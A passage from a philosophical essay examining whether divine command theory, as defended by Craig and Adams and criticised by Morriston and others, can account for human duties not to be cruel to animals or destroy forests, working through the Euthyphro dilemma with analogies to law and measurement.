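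Craig may therefore be right that a preacher can persuade some people to treat animals better by telling them that God requires it. The preacher can also tell them how much a piglet suffers when it is cut, and so can an atheist. Neither experiment compared the two messages, so we can't tell which would help animals more.

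## Are duties to animals arbitrary if God commands them?

Suppose a preacher says that God forbids cruelty to dogs, and someone asks why. If the preacher answers that God forbids it because it is wrong, then it was wrong before God forbade it, and the command can't be what makes it wrong. If he answers that it is wrong only because God forbids it, then it looks as if God could have commanded us to torture dogs, and torturing them would have been our duty.

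The puzzle comes from Plato's *Euthyphro*. Euthyphro is prosecuting his own father for the murder of a servant. His family think this is impious, but he is sure they misunderstand how the gods see it. Socrates asks him whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

Craig can't say that God forbids cruelty because people already have a duty to avoid it, since on his account there are no duties until God commands something. Critics raise several objections to the other answer, which Miller, in *Euthyphro Dilemma*, takes care to separate. Three of them bear on the dog:

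1. God could have commanded cruelty to dogs, and it would then have been a duty.
2. God had no reason to forbid cruelty to dogs, so the prohibition is a whim.
3. God did have a reason, such as the dog's pain, but then that reason is what makes cruelty wrong, and the command adds nothing.

Answering one of these objections may not help a theist with the others. If he argues that God's command isn't arbitrary because God had a reason for it, he invites the objection that the command adds nothing to that reason.

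Craig and Adams base duties, but not goodness, on God's commands, so neither has to say that a dog's pain was harmless until God gave a command. Milliken (2009), in *Euthyphro, the Good, and the Right*, complains that textbook critics treat "good" and "right" as if they were the same.

### Could God have commanded cruelty?

The medieval philosopher William of Ockham accepted that theft and adultery would be obligatory if God commanded them, though Adams points out that Ockham thought such a command was only logically possible, not something God might really give. Hardly any theist now wants to say that torturing dogs would be obligatory if God commanded it.

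Craig answers, in Reasonable Faith's *What is The Euthyphro Dilemma?*, that "God wills something because he is good". On this view, God is loving and kind by nature and could not have been otherwise. His commands have to reflect that nature, so he could not have commanded us to torture dogs.

The theologian Matthew Flannagan supports this answer with an argument in Moral Apologetics' *Divine Command Theory and the Euthyphro Dilemma*. The critic has to claim both that God could command some terrible act and that the act could not be a duty. But God, as theists conceive him, is fully informed, loving and just. If such a being could command us to hurt a dog, there must be circumstances in which someone loving and fully informed would approve of hurting it, as when a vet has a good reason to do so. In those circumstances, it is no longer obvious that hurting the dog would be wrong. If nothing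 could justify the act, as with burning a dog for fun, a loving God could not command it.

This is a good answer to the objection that God could have commanded anything. But it works because we can already tell what a loving being would approve of, partly by looking at what happens to the dog.

Morriston (2009), in *What if God commanded something terrible?*, considers a being who can do everything God can do and can also choose to command cruelty. That being seems more powerful than God, so God isn't all-powerful. Morriston admits that theists could accept this conclusion and say that God has the best possible combination of qualities, even if some less admirable being would have more options.

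Critics then ask what would follow if, impossibly, a perfectly good God commanded us to burn dogs. Divine command theory seems to imply that burning them would be a duty. Choo (2022), in *Conversational implicatures cannot save divine command theory*, reports that most defenders appeal to the standard logic of "if" sentences, which makes any sentence that begins with an impossible supposition trivially true. "If a perfectly good God commanded us to burn dogs, it would be our duty" would then be true, but so would "If a perfectly good God commanded us to burn dogs, it would still be wrong". Both would be true only because the supposition is impossible, so we would learn nothing about dogs from either.

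Morriston doesn't accept this rule. He argues that even if God can't be evil, it is true that if God were evil, he would not be good, and false that if God were evil, he would be good. Franks and Davis, in *Counterpossibles and the 'Terrible' Divine Command Deity*, reply that his way of assessing such sentences is flawed. Philipp Kremers suggests instead that critics really have in mind a being like God but less than perfectly good, whose cruel orders would bind nobody. Choo thinks this misreads the critics, who have made it clear that they mean a perfectly good God, but he allows that Kremers's suggestion may explain why the sentence about duty sounds false to them.

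Our feelings about the case are poor evidence, because when we try to imagine perfect love ordering people to burn dogs for no reason, we tend to imagine either something less than perfect love or a different act. Wielenberg makes a clearer point in a passage that Choo quotes. He says that on divine command theory, God has the power to make any act a duty, and only his character stops him from using it. It would be disturbing if God's kindness were the only thing that ruled out a duty to burn dogs.

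### What if only a loving God's commands bind us?

Adams avoids that result by making love part of what gives God's commands their authority. On his theory, an act is wrong if it is contrary to the commands of a *loving* God. If an all-powerful sadist ordered us to burn dogs, we would have no duty to obey, even though he could punish us. Milliken defends this with a comparison from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. A gangster and a government may threaten people with the same force, but the gangster's orders create no obligations. Thomas Hobbes, by contrast, based God's authority on God's "irresistible power", which a sadist could also have.

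So nobody would have a duty to obey the sadist. But Morriston points out that Adams also has to say it wouldn't be wrong to obey him. If there is no loving God, nothing is contrary to a loving God's commands, so burning the dog breaks no duty. The same follows if a loving God exists but has given no commands that apply to animals.

On Adams's theory, causing intense and prolonged suffering counts strongly towards an act's being wrong only in worlds with the right sort of God. Morriston thinks this can't be right, because he takes it to be a necessary truth that causing such suffering counts strongly towards an act's being wrong. He allows that other considerations might outweigh the suffering. If a madman would blow up the planet unless somebody tortured a dog, torturing the dog might be permissible, but its suffering would still count heavily against doing it.

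Morriston discusses two replies from Adams. The first is that we can judge those other worlds from our own, where a loving God exists and disapproves of cruelty wherever he imagines it. The second is that if there is no God, Adams would conclude that his own theory is false and that "cruelty is still wrong" for some other reason. Similarly, a chemist who thought that water was a substance called XYZ, and then learned that there is no XYZ, would look for a better theory of water rather than conclude that there is no water. Adams admires the Purka, a clan who apparently changed gods when theirs demanded human sacrifice.

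Morriston thinks better of Adams for this but still sees no reason to accept that cruelty might not have been wrong. The reply about water is a bigger problem for Craig than for Adams. Adams is surer that cruelty is wrong than of any theory about what makes it wrong. Anyone in the same position who comes to doubt that God exists should give up Craig's first premise before giving up the duty to the dog.

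James Rissler, another theist, is readier to accept terrible commands. He argues that God's reasons may be so far beyond our understanding that we can't rule out a good purpose behind an order to torture children. In his view, someone who has tried and failed to doubt that the order came from God ought to obey it. Morriston imagines such a man, Abe, whose pastor and whole congregation tell him that the order couldn't have come from God and that he needs psychiatric help. Abe has no evidence that they lack, only a conviction he can't shake off. Rissler himself thinks that everybody else should try to stop Abe, which makes it hard to believe that Abe is being reasonable. If Abe were convinced that God wanted him to torture his dogs, his neighbours would take the dogs away, and the religious ones wouldn't think they were interfering with God's plans.

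Theists who rule out cruel divine commands must still explain passages such as the order to kill the Amalekites' sheep and donkeys. *Matt Flannagan and Paul Copan's Did God Really Command Genocide?*, from Moral Apologetics, argues that the Bible contains difficult commands but no intrinsically evil ones. To apply this distinction to a particular passage, readers must already have an idea of what counts as evil.

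### Is kindness good because God is kind?

Craig's answer also depends on the claim that God's nature is good. In *Must There Be a Standard of Moral Goodness Apart from God?*, Morriston (2001) asks Craig a new version of Plato's question. Is God good because he is kind, or is kindness good because God is kind? If God is good because he is kind, then kindness was already a good quality, and a woman who sits up all night with an injured dog would be good in that respect even if there were no God.

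Craig chooses the other answer in Reasonable Faith's *#46 The Euthyphro Dilemma Once More* (2008), where he compares God's nature to the sound of a live orchestra. A recording has high fidelity if it sounds like the orchestra, but the orchestra doesn't have to sound like anything else. Likewise, kindness is good because God is kind, and God doesn't have to match any further standard. Craig adds that being ultimate is different from being arbitrary. Nothing explains why the last step in an explanation is as it is, but it doesn't follow that it could have been different.

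He is right about that, and the orchestra shows that something can set a standard without having to meet it. But a perfect recording of an orchestra playing out of tune also has high fidelity, so knowing that a recording resembles its original doesn't tell us whether it is worth hearing. Similarly, if we know that kindness resembles God, we still have to know whether God is worth resembling.

William Alston, an American philosopher who offered advice to divine command theorists without being one, had a similar idea. In his view the supreme standard of goodness is God himself, and his features are good "just because they are features of God". Alston compared God to the metre bar in Paris. If someone asks why a table is a metre long, we can answer that it is the same length as the bar, but it would be silly to then ask what makes the bar a metre long.

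Morriston answers that the bar only fixed which length people call a "metre". If the bar had melted, the table would still have been the same length. Believers might similarly learn what goodness is by taking God as their example, and the woman with the injured dog could still be good if God did not exist. Alston accepts that the French chose their bar arbitrarily, but says that God's role is not arbitrary in this way. The natural explanation is that only God is perfectly loving and just, but then love and justice seem to be what matters.

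Alston also replies that every explanation has to stop somewhere. Morriston accepts this but asks why we shouldn't stop at love and justice, without adding that they are good only because one particular individual has them. (He sets aside the old doctrine that God and God's nature are the same thing. It would remove the problem, but Morriston can't make sense of it.)

The theist could say that when we admire the woman for looking after the dog, we are noticing a likeness to God without realising it, and nothing in our experience rules this out. But we can see what is good about her behaviour from what she does for the dog, and learning that God would do the same is a better reason to admire God than to admire her.

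Morriston thinks that theists would lose little by admitting that kindness is good in itself. God would still know better than anyone what people ought to do. As creator, he would still have determined what harms dogs. He could also create new duties, such as keeping the Sabbath. He could not change the standard of goodness, but he can't do that on Craig's view either, since God did not choose his own nature. Craig would lose more, because he wants to argue from the existence of moral values to the existence of God.

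### Did God have a reason to forbid it?

Even if God could not have commanded cruelty, we can still ask whether he had a reason to forbid it. Secular Frontier's *The Euthyphro Dilemma, Part 2* separates these questions using Asura, the imaginary cruel creator. Asura's nature makes him command torture in every possible world where he exists, yet there is no good reason for his commands. He has a motive, as does a manager who refuses to hire people of a certain race, but nothing really supports either decision.

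So Craig has to say more than that God's commands follow from his unchanging nature. He does so in his 2008 letter, where he writes that God forbids the rape of children because it would be "unjust and injurious to them". He can likewise say that God forbids people to burn dogs because it hurts the dogs, which is an excellent reason and shows that the prohibition isn't arbitrary.

Miller describes how a theist might argue that even this reason depends on God. On this view, the dog's pain counts against burning it because God is perfectly loving by nature. But a loving God presumably cares about the pain because of how it feels to the dog, as a kind vet does.

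The Christian philosopher John Hare points out, in OUPblog's *Divine Command Theory and moral obligation*, that "arbitrary" has an older sense, in which a decision is arbitrary if someone has the right to make it either way. Nobody could do every good thing, so God may choose which to require without ignoring anything relevant. Theists disagree about how much he can choose. According to Moral Apologetics' *Summary of Stephen Evans, God and Moral Obligation, Chapter 2*, the medieval philosopher Duns Scotus thought that some of the Ten Commandments could have been different, whereas Aquinas thought that human nature settled what they had to be once God had created it. Such discretion makes sense for some duties to animals. God might require one person to take in stray dogs and another to visit prisoners, but it makes much less sense to suppose that he might have left people free to burn dogs.

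### From the dog's pain to the duty

If the dog's pain is God's reason, the theist's account has three parts:

- **P**: burning the dog causes it terrible pain.
- **C**: because of this pain, God commands people not to burn it.
- **D**: because of this command, people have a duty not to burn it.

The objection that the command adds nothing is that P could lead to D without C.

P seems to give a reason to us as well as to God. Secular Frontier argues that whatever supports a command to spare dogs must be something about sparing dogs, and that if it is a real reason, it applies to anyone who can act on it. It is hard to see how a dog's pain could give God a reason to tell a man to stop burning it without also giving the man a reason to stop. Moral Apologetics points to a possible exception, which is that God may know things we don't. If God forbade us to drain a certain pond, he might foresee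 consequences that we couldn't. But this exception doesn't cover a man who sets fire to a dog, because he already knows that it hurts.

The best theistic reply admits that an animal's pain gives us a reason but denies that this reason is already a duty. Flannagan and Copan observe that a judge's reasons for a verdict are not the verdict, and that a university's reasons for awarding a doctorate are not the doctorate. Choo, in *On The Third Option to the Euthyphro Dilemma*, compares God to a government with good reasons for allowing smoking only in certain areas. Until it makes a law, nobody has a *legal* duty to smoke only there. If we have a duty because God commands it, and God commands it because of the animal's pain, it doesn't follow that we have the duty because of the pain alone.

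A speed limit is an even simpler example. The danger of fast driving gives a legislature a reason to set a limit of 30 miles an hour, but a driver doing 33 on an empty street has no legal duty to slow down until the legislature sets that limit.

Choo considers the atheist group Real Atheology's objection that if the reasons against cruelty are strong enough to oblige God not to command it, they must be strong enough to oblige us not to commit it. Choo answers that God has no obligations, and that a loving God would not command cruelty, though he has no duty not to. That answer is consistent, but the critic doesn't need to claim that God has duties, only to ask whether the dog's pain can give us duties.

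Some duties are like speed limits, because a law often settles details that could have been different. Legislators could have chosen 25 or 35, and drivers are safer if everyone follows the same rule. But suppose a man in a country with no speed limits drives at 90 past a school as the children are coming out. He does something terribly wrong, even though he breaks no law. A law passed the next day would make such driving illegal and let the police arrest people for it, but putting children in danger was already wrong.

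Burning a dog, like driving at 90 past a school, leaves no detail for a lawgiver to settle, and it seems fully wrong before anyone makes a law. By contrast, only a court can convict someone, and only a university can award its degrees, because courts and universities created convictions and degrees for their own purposes. A theist who assumes that moral duties also need an institution or a lawgiver is assuming what they have to prove.

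### Can the theist rescue the command?

Miller suggests that God's command may be necessary because reasons conflict. Suppose scientists want to do a painful experiment on a dog that might lead to a treatment for sick children. There are strong reasons both to spare the dog and to help the children, and people who understand both may be unable to say which outweighs the other. If God forbade the experiment, the scientists would know what to do, and their duty might consist in his having decided the question.

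Adams thinks that a loving God could have given different commands about euthanasia from the ones Adams believes God gave. Bass asks why we would need God to decide such a question. If either rule would be good enough, perhaps people need no rule. If they do need one, for example to avoid confusion, they can vote on it. Bass may be overlooking that voters, unlike a perfectly good God, can choose badly. But a man burning a dog for fun raises neither a need for a common rule nor a conflict of reasons, since the only thing to weigh against the dog's pain is his amusement.

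A theist can give a better answer by distinguishing human laws from God's. We can see that burning a dog is wrong before any parliament forbids it. But if God exists, he has always forbidden it, and our consciences may be how we know. In that case, nobody has ever observed such pain in a world without God's command. The act seems fully wrong even without a human law because God's law already forbids it. The theist can say the same about the driver outside the school.

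This is a serious reply, and no observation could refute it. We can only imagine that God had not given the command and consider whether the duty still seems to hold. The Christian writer C. S. Lewis thought it would. In *The Problem of Pain*, he wrote that what God commands is always something "we ought to do even if" God had, impossibly, not commanded it. Gel begins his 2026 article against Craig with this passage.

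Gel compares God's commands to an instruction manual. God knows better than we do what makes a human life go well, so his commands tell us how to avoid ruining ours, as a manual tells us how to avoid breaking a machine. The machine is just as fragile without the manual. This clearly explains how commands could be useful without creating duties, but Gel's manual is about what is good for people. To help with the dog, it would also have to cover what fire does to dogs.

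A theist who disagrees with Lewis may say that we shouldn't trust our imaginations about cases so far from anything we know. That is reasonable, but it leaves him without a positive reason to think the duty would disappear.

Milliken thinks every duty needs somebody to require it, which ought to help the divine command theorist, but he argues that animals can do the requiring themselves. They want us not to hurt them and can tell us so in a rudimentary way, and "anyone who has ever had a dog" knows what these demands are like. He uses this to explain how even the only person in the universe could have duties to animals. If he is right, a dog's yelp can impose the requirement that God's command was supposed to impose, and the step from P to D no longer has to go through C. However, burning a dog too weak to yelp would be no less wrong, even though that dog may make no demand.

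### Murphy's alternative

Mark Murphy, who believes in God, has tried to keep God in the explanation without relying on commands. Miller lists a 1998 article by Murphy among the proposals that base morality on God's *intentions*. On such a theory, people have a duty to spare dogs because God intends them to, whether or not he has said so, which would make his silence about animals less of a problem. But Miller notes that Plato's question applies to all theories of this type. God presumably intends us to spare the dog because burning hurts it, so we can ask, as we did about the command, whether the pain could create the duty without the intention.

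In *God and Moral Law* (2011), which Wielenberg cites for the view that there can be duties without divine commands, Murphy proposed that God and the natures of creatures together explain moral requirements. Some medieval theologians similarly held that when a fire heats a kettle, God and the fire both bring it about, and the fire really does heat the kettle. On Murphy's view, the dog's pain could contribute to the duty directly, with no command in between.

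Murphy's view avoids the worst of the dilemma, since God and the dog both help explain the duty. An atheist will ask why the dog's pain can't explain it without God, and Murphy's answer depends on a wider theory in which God helps explain everything. Craig could adopt the view only by making a large concession, that something about the dog partly grounds the duty.

### Forests and animals that feel nothing

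So far God's reason has been easy to find. But Craig thinks that God has also told us to look after forests, and animals that feel nothing, and their pain can't be his reason because they have none. Suppose that a forest no longer has any sentient animals in it, and that a man wants to flatten it for fun. God might have various reasons to forbid this:

| Possible reason | Is it open to someone who doesn't believe in God? |
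|---|---|
| People or animals elsewhere need the forest | Yes |
| The trees are alive and have a good of their own | Yes, if biocentrists such as Taylor are right |
| The forest is ancient, beautiful and full of different species | Yes, if such things are worth keeping for their own sake |
| The forest shows us something of God | No |
| The forest belongs to God, who wants to keep it | No |

If God's reason is one of the first three, an atheist can share it.

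On OUPblog, Hare thinks Adams's idea that things are good because they resemble God doesn't explain the excellence of natural kinds very well. He proposes that things can also be good because they draw us to God or show that God is present. Many believers feel closer to God in a forest than in the cow pasture that might replace it, though both are part of God's creation. If the forest shows more of God than the pasture, this is probably because of its age, its beauty and the variety of life in it, which an atheist can also admire. The theist may answer that these qualities matter only because they reveal God, but he would then have to persuade atheists who love forests that they are mistaken about what they love.

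God's ownership is a good reason for a steward to leave the forest alone, but it doesn't explain why God wants it left alone. If God had no reason, the command would be like Bass's example of an order never to step on the cracks in the sidewalk.

God could, however, have a reason that is too weak to create a duty by itself. Many people think it would be a pity to flatten the forest, but are unsure whether the man would be breaking a duty if no person or animal lost anything by it. The comparison with human law is much more convincing here than it was for the dog. A city council may protect one old building and let a developer knock down another that is nearly as well worth keeping. The developer has a duty to keep the first only because the council decided to protect it. God could likewise protect some forests and leave others to farmers, and nobody would accuse him of ignoring anything important.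 A command not to pull the wings off flies that feel nothing could create a duty in the same way, even if the only reason for it were that flies are marvellously made.

Divine command theory is therefore more plausible for forests and unfeeling flies than for dogs. This partly supports Craig's claim that God's commands cover more than sentient beings, but only if God actually issued such commands, which believers have to infer. Human law can also protect a forest, but a later parliament could repeal it, and in a country that had never passed such a law, the man with the bulldozer would have no legal duty to spare the forest.
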